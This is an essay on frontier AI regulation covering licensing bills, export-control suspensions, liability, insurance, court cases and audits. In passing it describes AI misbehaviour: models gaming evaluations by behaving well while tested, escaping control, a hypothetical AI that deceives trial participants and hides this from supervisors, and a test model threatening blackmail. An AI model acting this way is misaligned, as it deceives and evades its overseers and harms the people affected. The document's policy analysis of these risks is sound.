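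Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar went further in private talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson attended a White House event with AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

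Anthropic then circulated a bill of its own. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The government would get some of its evidence from outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

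Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from politically motivated orders, but the government must then build a technical case against a model before it can stop anything. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale of the thresholds. Because the test concerns foreseeable harm, a court wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but officials would need strong evidence about an event that has never happened. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that includes emergency powers.

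The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is at the strict end. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is at the lenient end. It expressly authorises no compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. Developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mondaq. Classified benchmarks determine which models qualify, so the public can't tell whether a company should have taken part.

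| Proposal | Power before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development until an agency exists | In both houses since September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government may block a model; company may sue | No agreed bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce may ask a judge to block a model | Private draft in circulation |
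| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal testing, with no pass mark | In committee since September 2025 |
| Warner's 45-day bill | Compulsory access for 45 days | Not law |
| Warner's July bill | Compulsory access for 21 days, then optional advice | In committee since July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061* |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | In force |

Any bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. But there is some movement towards letting the government stop a model. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group,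 has called for the government to have authority to halt deployments that carry such risks.

### Blocking a model without a licensing law

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order promising voluntary review. That same month, his administration showed that it could stop a model anyway, using an export-control directive to take two of Anthropic's most advanced models offline. AFP puts the suspension at nearly three weeks.

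Export controls restrict what companies may sell or share abroad. They let officials act fast, but they don't provide a safety standard, an application process or a deadline for AI models. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so orders are hard to contest. In August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the administration treated models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and used opaque standards to judge national security risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

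The June directive weakens the claim that rejecting a licensing law keeps the government out of release decisions. A statute could give companies published criteria, reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic's bill would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and the company has an obvious interest in that clause after the June directive. The clause would make the rules more predictable, but if the statute's criteria were too narrow, officials would have no other authority to use.

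### Drugs, aircraft and Chinese chatbots

Supporters of licensing often point to the FDA. A drug company must ask permission before it tests a new drug on people, run trials in stages, and then submit the results for approval. The FDA can also restrict or withdraw a drug later. The process is worthwhile partly because it creates knowledge, since companies run expensive trials that they might otherwise skip.

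In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They find that it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. A pill has a fixed composition, but a developer can change a model or connect it to new tools after approval. Drug regulators broadly know which harms to look for and can estimate their frequency, but nobody can assign reliable probabilities to an AI catastrophe. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, while a model can harm people who never used it. Responsibility for a model is also divided among the developer, the cloud provider and the deployer.

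Carpenter and Ezell don't reject licensing outright, but they think governments could first learn from lighter rules and better tests. Their objections apply most strongly to a single approval of a finished product. A licence that began at training, limited the permitted uses and required a new review after major changes would answer their first objection, but it wouldn't provide the missing probabilities.

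Aviation shows what can happen when an authority lets the applicant do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work, because Boeing has more engineers with the relevant knowledge. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amended version of an aircraft design from the 1960s. The MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor.

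Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful during development without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know was told. FAA officials agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual based on the earlier, weaker version. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying until the second. The House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's excessive delegation.

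The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that an authority needs its own engineers, direct access to the evidence and prompt notice of design changes. It doesn't prove that governments must do every test themselves, because air safety had improved for decades while testing was delegated to manufacturers. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. A licence based mainly on developers' own test reports would repeat the reliance on the manufacturer that failed with the MAX.

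China already has something close to a licensing system for public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that can influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is officially a filing, but a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can offer the service widely. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials tested models themselves, and one company said it failed its first attempt without a clear reason and waited months to pass.

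A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks and set numerical targets for companies. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last target is unusual because it limits excessive caution. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

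China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without destroying the industry, but it offers much less evidence about catastrophic risk. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination or commercial wrongdoing, and a set of test questions is far better at showing whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers than whether an agent might escape control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it deploys internally.

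### How often a licence would be wrong

Even an honest and competent authority will make mistakes. Suppose it receives 100 applications and 5 of the models are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and the authority blocks every flagged model. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
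|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Approved | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The authority blocks four of the five dangerous models, but only about 30% of the models it blocks are dangerous (4 ÷ 13.5). The fifth dangerous model is released with official approval, and users may trust it more than they would have trusted an unlicensed one.

Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Licensing prevents 4*H* of harm and causes 9.5*D* of loss, so, leaving aside running costs, the benefit exceeds the loss if *H* is more than about 2.4 times *D*. If only 1 of the 100 models were dangerous, the test would catch 0.8 and wrongly block 9.9, and *H* would have to exceed about 12 times *D*. Licensing therefore makes most sense for models that might cause mass casualties,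 and least for those whose likely failures are frequent but small.

A second review would reduce the number of harmless models blocked. If it confirmed 90% of the flagged dangerous models and cleared 80% of the flagged harmless ones, the authority would block 3.6 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones. But the number of dangerous models approved would rise from 1 to 1.4, because the second review would clear some that the first had caught.

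In practice the authority wouldn't know its own error rates. With ten applications a year, it would see one dangerous model every two years on average. It would find out if a model it approved caused a disaster, but it might never learn that a model it blocked was harmless. If a model could recognise a test and behave well until it ended, the true error rate would be higher than the measured one.

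### Objections and replies

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises. The authority would depend on developers for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Warner's July bill would put experts from AI companies on a federal risk board, though they would have to disclose their financial ties and sit out decisions that directly benefit them or their employers. Published reasons for decisions and independent tests would also reduce the risk of capture. Supporters can fairly reply that companies already write their own safety frameworks, so the current system gives industry even more control. Still, licences are very valuable to companies, which gives them more reason to lobby the authority.

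Licensing could also protect incumbents. When OpenAI called for licences in 2023, critics suspected that it wanted to burden its rivals. High thresholds reduce this problem by applying only to companies that can afford the paperwork. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Delay may matter more, because an established developer can sell its approved models while it waits for a decision, but a challenger with only one model has nothing to sell. Fixed deadlines for decisions would help the challenger, and so would reviewing older models under the same standard.

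It would also be difficult to find people who can do the work. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. He suggests giving the work to the Commerce Department, which has experience with testing and export controls, to the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and supercomputers, or to a new agency. The NSA, Warner's choice, knows a great deal about hacking but could tell the public little about its findings. Because there are few frontier developers, a government would need a small group of excellent evaluators rather than a large bureaucracy. It would have to pay them well, give them substantial computing power and let them decide quickly.

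Approval of an open-weight model is irreversible because the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, so the authority has to test what it could do after modification. Warner's July bill allows for this by covering models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous levels of performance. Similar abilities may still appear later in cheaper models that the rules don't cover, so a licence may only delay their spread.

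A government can keep a foreign company's product off its own market, as China does, and few large companies would give up American or European customers to avoid a review. But the government can't stop someone abroad from publishing weights or using a model to attack a domestic network. Opponents also argue that American delays would help China catch up, although a review of 21 to 45 days is short compared with the months some Chinese companies have waited for acceptance.

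How much delaying a model's release helps depends on what people do with the extra time. Warner's July bill would let operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure test a frontier model against their own systems before its release. They could then repair weaknesses before an attacker had the same tool, whether an American or a foreign company made it.

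## Making developers pay for harm

Even a careful licensing authority would approve some dangerous models, and licensing doesn't compensate the people they injure. Fines don't compensate them either, because a developer that breaks California's or New York's law pays the state. Injured people who want compensation normally have to sue under tort law, which deals with wrongful injuries outside a contract. Supporters of liability expect it to prevent harm as well, because a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Officials also don't need to work out in advance which precautions are best.

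### How a claim runs

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling agent from a software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The agent wrongly cancels an urgent scan, and the patient dies. The family has to get through five steps to win damages from the developer.

1. Duty. The developer must have had a legal duty to protect people like the patient. American courts usually accept this for foreseeable physical injuries, even to strangers. They are much more reluctant when a stranger has lost only money, so a shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent brought down its payment provider may have no claim.
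2. Breach or defect. The family must show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. The developer holds the training records and test results, and extracting them through the courts is expensive. Even with the records, experts may be unable to explain why the model made this mistake.
3. Causation. The carelessness or defect must have led to the death. The hospital wrote the agent's instructions, the software firm chose its tools, and a clerk might have noticed the cancellation. Each can blame the others.
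4. Damage. The law must recognise the loss. A death qualifies, but many social harms don't. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives political disinformation and election interference as examples that tort law can't handle.
5. Remedy. A court can order compensation and occasionally punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish and deter. The family gets the money only if the defendant or its insurer has it.

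Contracts can also weaken a claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that companies selling AI legal help often limit their liability in their terms of service. Many of their customers also turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, which makes it hard for them to sue. In the hospital example, such terms would bind the hospital but normally not the patient.

Deliberate misuse makes causation even harder to prove. If a criminal uses a model to shut down the hospital's network, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes reject that argument when the crime was foreseeable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should carry a similar responsibility. But a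 criminal can often choose among several models, whereas radiation from a nuclear plant has only one source. If three rival models would have given the same help, the family will struggle to prove that this developer's carelessness made a difference.

Some harms are too indirect for any court to hold a developer liable. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. Meta would not be liable if the same release helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurried in response, and OpenAI then caused an accident.

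### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care | Nobody agrees on what reasonable care requires |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | A court or legislature must first apply the rule to AI |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings | The claimant usually has to show that a safer design was possible |

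A company can be negligent even if it follows normal industry practice. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most owners carried none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry some legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice. A claimant could also use the safety framework that a developer publishes under California's SB 53 as evidence, which gives developers another reason to keep it vague.

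In a negligence case, a claimant has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law doesn't count "don't build the system" as such a precaution. A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to invent better safeguards, because it requires only care that is already well established. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the complexity of AI can hide the facts, so a claimant may lose even when the developer probably made a mistake.

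Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a company that blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both must pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were. He wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of some frontier systems similarly.

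Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that this would discourage useful innovation, and see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies that governments can subsidise AI's benefits directly instead of letting developers leave strangers to bear its harms. *Law Proofing the Future* prefers private insurance, which people could buy for themselves as they do for medical bills. That would compensate victims but give developers no reason to be careful.

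Product liability lies between the other two rules. It is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle of a batch. Most serious AI faults would be design defects, present in every copy of the model. For these, many American states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which raises the same technical dispute as negligence.

### How much care a company will pay for

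Economists describe the company's choice with a simple model. The company spends *x* on care. An accident causing harm *H* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. A company that must pay for all the harm chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* is the harm from an accident in dollars. This sum is also the total cost to society, so the company stops spending at the right point, where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. But a company whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* can lose only *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and takes too little care. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

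Suppose that *H* is $100 billion and that spending $0.5 billion on safety cuts the risk from 2% to 1%.

| | Cost without the spending | Cost with the spending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | 2% × $100bn = $2.0bn | $0.5bn + 1% × $100bn = $1.5bn | Spends |
| Company with $20bn | 2% × $20bn = $0.4bn | $0.5bn + 1% × $20bn = $0.7bn | Doesn't spend |

Spending the $0.5 billion saves the company 1% of whatever it stands to lose, so the spending is worthwhile only if the company stands to lose more than $50 billion.

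A negligence rule changes this result. If a court would count the $0.5 billion as reasonable care, a company that spends it owes nothing after an accident. The company then compares $0.5 billion with 2% of its assets, and it spends the money if it has more than $25 billion. A negligence rule would therefore work on a company with $30 billion, while strict liability would not. However, the court has to know the right level of care, which is unlikely for frontier models.

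Whether AI companies could pay for a disaster they caused depends on its size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. Using figures from mid-2025, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to rely on their investors, but both have grown a great deal since. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

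A company's high valuation does more to deter harm than to compensate victims. The owners would fear losing that value, but after a catastrophe the shares might be worth very little, just when the company needed to raise money to pay victims.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that developers' limited assets distort their decisions less than the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to leave safety research to rivals. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but the argument applies much less to one that costs $1 trillion, which would ruin almost any company.

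### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies before a catastrophe happens, because no court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the legal system. A court can still collect after a smaller accident that might easily have been much worse, so Weil would add punitive damages in those cases, equal to the expected harm of the disaster the company had risked.

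He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive a further $20 million.

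Under current American law, claimants would rarely get such an award. They would have to prove malice or recklessness. The punitive part is also 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil believes legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A statute could remove the need to prove recklessness, but companies might still challenge the size of the awards.

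The calculation also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury does so later, when an actual failure has revealed something about the system. That is a fair point, but a regulator can require a precaution based on a rough judgement that a danger is serious, while a jury must put a dollar figure on the danger.

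The drug-trial example doesn't account for how often a risky deployment produces a near miss. If only one in ten does, a company imposes $2 billion of expected harm with each deployment but pays only $200 million on average. Full deterrence would then require a $20 billion award, and some developers couldn't pay that either.

Weil admits that his scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses. He also warns that companies could learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk in place. He would therefore award these damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. Even so, a court would have nothing to punish beforehand if a model behaved well until it had the chance to do enormous damage.

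### Compulsory insurance

Insurance also brings the cost forward, because the company pays a premium every year. If the insurer charges less for safer conduct, the company saves money immediately by taking care. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy or investors supplied enough capital instead. This would give insurers some of the power of a licensing authority.

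Insurers have so far covered small AI accidents much better than large ones. According to Trout, brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for the kinds of AI failure seen by 2025, such as false information or copyright violations. Few of those policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have responded by adding exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard American policies, prepared wording that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities.

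AI developers have almost no insurance against catastrophes. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for any one error. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

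A badly designed insurance requirement would change little. If the law demanded about $100 million of cover from many companies and allowed exclusions, Trout expects insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and ban them from using captives to provide it.

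Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much voluntarily. Based on his conversations with them, Trout expects annual premiums of about 6–10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects no market for cover far above $500 million. Governments would have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or force the insurance industry to share the risk.

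Even $20 billion of insurance wouldn't change the company's decision in the worked example. The company has $20 billion of its own, so it and its insurer would together have $40 billion at stake. Halving the risk would save them an expected $0.4 billion, less than the $0.5 billion it costs. The insurer could do more good by insisting on cheaper precautions.

Not all insurers do this. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more where it finds problems. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability without making anyone safer. Insurance also weakens the client's reason to be careful, because the insurer covers the losses. Trout expects a specialised mutual insurer to perform best because its owners would bear one another's losses.

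### Sharing the cost, as nuclear plants do

The United States has required pooled liability coverage for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of coverage.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15.0 billion |
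| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Total for one accident | | About $16.3 billion |

The owners owe nothing above this limit, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. In exchange, the owners accept all liability for damage to the public and must waive most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. People living near a plant therefore don't have to find out whether the operator or one of its suppliers made the mistake.

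This can get money to people quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the largest payout under the Act. No American accident has yet needed the second layer. It would pay more slowly, because owners have to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the whole amount would take over six years.

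The limit could also be far too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because the nuclear industry doesn't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

The second layer also gives an individual owner little reason to take more care, because it contributes the same amount per reactor whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. Licensing, inspections and the fear of losing an expensive plant have to provide most of the incentive.

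Weil rejects this model for frontier AI for a related reason. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout, by contrast, has argued that the developer alone should bear strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophes.

The small number of AI developers is a practical obstacle to copying the nuclear pool. Each contribution is manageable when 95 reactors share the second layer, but five AI developers would have to provide $3 billion each to match it. Legislators could still copy the rule that makes one company answer for the whole accident, without copying the limit.

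### Liability law in Europe and America

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, one of two planned EU laws to make claims easier. It covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's or deployer's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

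The new Product Liability Directive survived. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) regards both measures as official recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date. A person can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline will have to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

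A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but presumptions can make this easier. If a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a frontier developer could have to pay if a defect in its model causes harm through another firm's app. Contracts can't exclude this liability.

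Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of private data. A business whose network an AI agent destroyed would get nothing. Nor would a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, although the abandoned directive might have helped the applicant. Developers can also defend themselves by showing that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could protect many frontier developers, who often discover what a model can do only after release.

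In the United States, state tort law applies unless a statute changes it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of 18 March 2026 would strengthen claims considerably, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). People could sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, and claim for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they wouldn't have to show that a better one existed. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the claimant could collect the full amount from either. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have no force.

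An earlier version of the proposal also let the federal and state attorneys general sue. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) warns that small developers might lack the resources to defend several cases at once. Strict liability could therefore favour large companies, which are best able to pay.

Other bills would protect developers, and some proposals offer a shield in return for certification. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from many claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its system to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish certain technical information. The Act's shield makes sense for mistakes that a competent professional can spot. It works badly for hidden faults in the model, because the developer is much better placed to find them and would have less reason to look.

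### The chatbot cases

American courts are testing these rules mainly on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense relationship with its chatbots and died by suicide. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the case. Judge Anne Conway rejected their early request to dismiss it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*. She also let product liability claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations.

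Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with four others from New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They didn't disclose the terms.

Many suits against OpenAI are still pending. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025 over his suicide, and OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Two more suits followed after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and his mother's estate in state court.

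OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss one case as a duplicate of the other. He refused on 13 April 2026 because encouraging suicide and encouraging violence against someone else raise different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The state case has joined a dozen others. On 16 October Tech Justice Law, which represents families, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The state of Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

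None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot caused a death. A settlement compensates the family, but it sets no precedent and can keep the evidence out of public view. Both companies added safety measures while the cases were under way, and in autumn 2025 Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Press coverage and political pressure were also increasing, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

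### Does liability make anyone more careful?

Medicine offers the most evidence, and it is mixed. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no association between the threat of malpractice claims and the quality of care. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in American military hospitals, where serving soldiers couldn't sue over their treatment but other patients could. Being unable to sue was associated with about 5% lower hospital spending and no measurable harm to health, which suggests that doctors order some treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages.

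Studies of manufacturers also have mixed results. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that research spending was higher where liability costs were moderate and lower where they were very high. Trout notes that increased liability sometimes has little effect on product safety, partly because customers avoid products they know are dangerous. Bystanders can't protect themselves this way, so liability should matter more for accidents that hurt them, such as an attack by an escaped AI agent, than for bad advice to a paying customer.

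Liability can also drive useful suppliers away. Around 1990, companies that sold plastics for medical implants faced a surge of lawsuits, and some large suppliers left the market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that invention of new implants then fell sharply, although inventors kept patenting new plastics at about the usual rate. Like those suppliers, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input that other firms build into risky products. It might stop serving hospitals if they brought in little revenue and a lot of legal risk.

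The most direct evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from oil and gas. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required producers to obtain a financial guarantee, making it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers reduced their output or left the industry, and environmental results improved. An earlier study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs that hazardous industries had shifted dangerous work to small firms with few assets.

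The Texas result is a reasonable guide for small AI companies whose likely accidents would cost millions of dollars, but not for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which no insurer would guarantee. The malpractice studies apply even less to frontier AI. Most doctors have insurance whose price barely reflects their own record, and courts handle thousands of similar injuries every year. A frontier developer, by contrast, could be unable to pay the first claim it faces for a catastrophic failure.

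## Auditing a frontier model and its developer

Licensing authorities, courts and insurers all need facts that the developer holds, and an audit lets outsiders check some of them. An audit can't block a release or compensate anyone by itself, but all three can use the results.

### The five steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent goes beyond its authorised task in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. An auditor would check this in five steps.

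1. Fix the claim. Nobody can test whether the agent is "safe". A usable claim names the version of the model, the safeguards around it, the behaviour in question and the limit. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as going beyond a task, for instance whether opening an unrelated file is enough.
2. Agree access. The auditor needs the version that customers or staff actually use, permission to switch its filters on and off, and a sample of logs from real work. An auditor who can use only the public product won't learn whether the model held back or a filter stopped it.
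3. Choose tests. Each test needs a hypothesis and a comparison. The agent might do the same task once with an easy way out of the permitted network and once without. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, "lack hypotheses and control conditions", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one famous Anthropic test, a model threatened blackmail after researchers had repeatedly tried to make it do so. That shows what the model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use.
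4. Gather evidence. The auditor runs its own tests, repeats some of the developer's, reads the logs and interviews staff. If the tests are clean but the logs contain several escapes, the auditor has learned something important about the tests.
5. State confidence and limits. The report gives the version, the dates, the conditions, the number of runs and the changes that would make the finding out of date. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not the conclusions, which is harder to guarantee when it also chooses and pays the auditor.

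### Auditing the model, the company or its compliance

An audit of the model would measure how often the agent exceeds its task. An audit of the company's practices would cover whether staff read the alerts, who can stop a run, and whether managers have overruled safety objections. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks the company's conduct against a legal requirement, such as the duty under California's SB 53 to follow its own published framework.

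A company can pass a compliance audit and still be dangerous if the law requires little. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. It doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so an employer can comply and keep using a tool with a large gap. Vague safety frameworks create the same problem.

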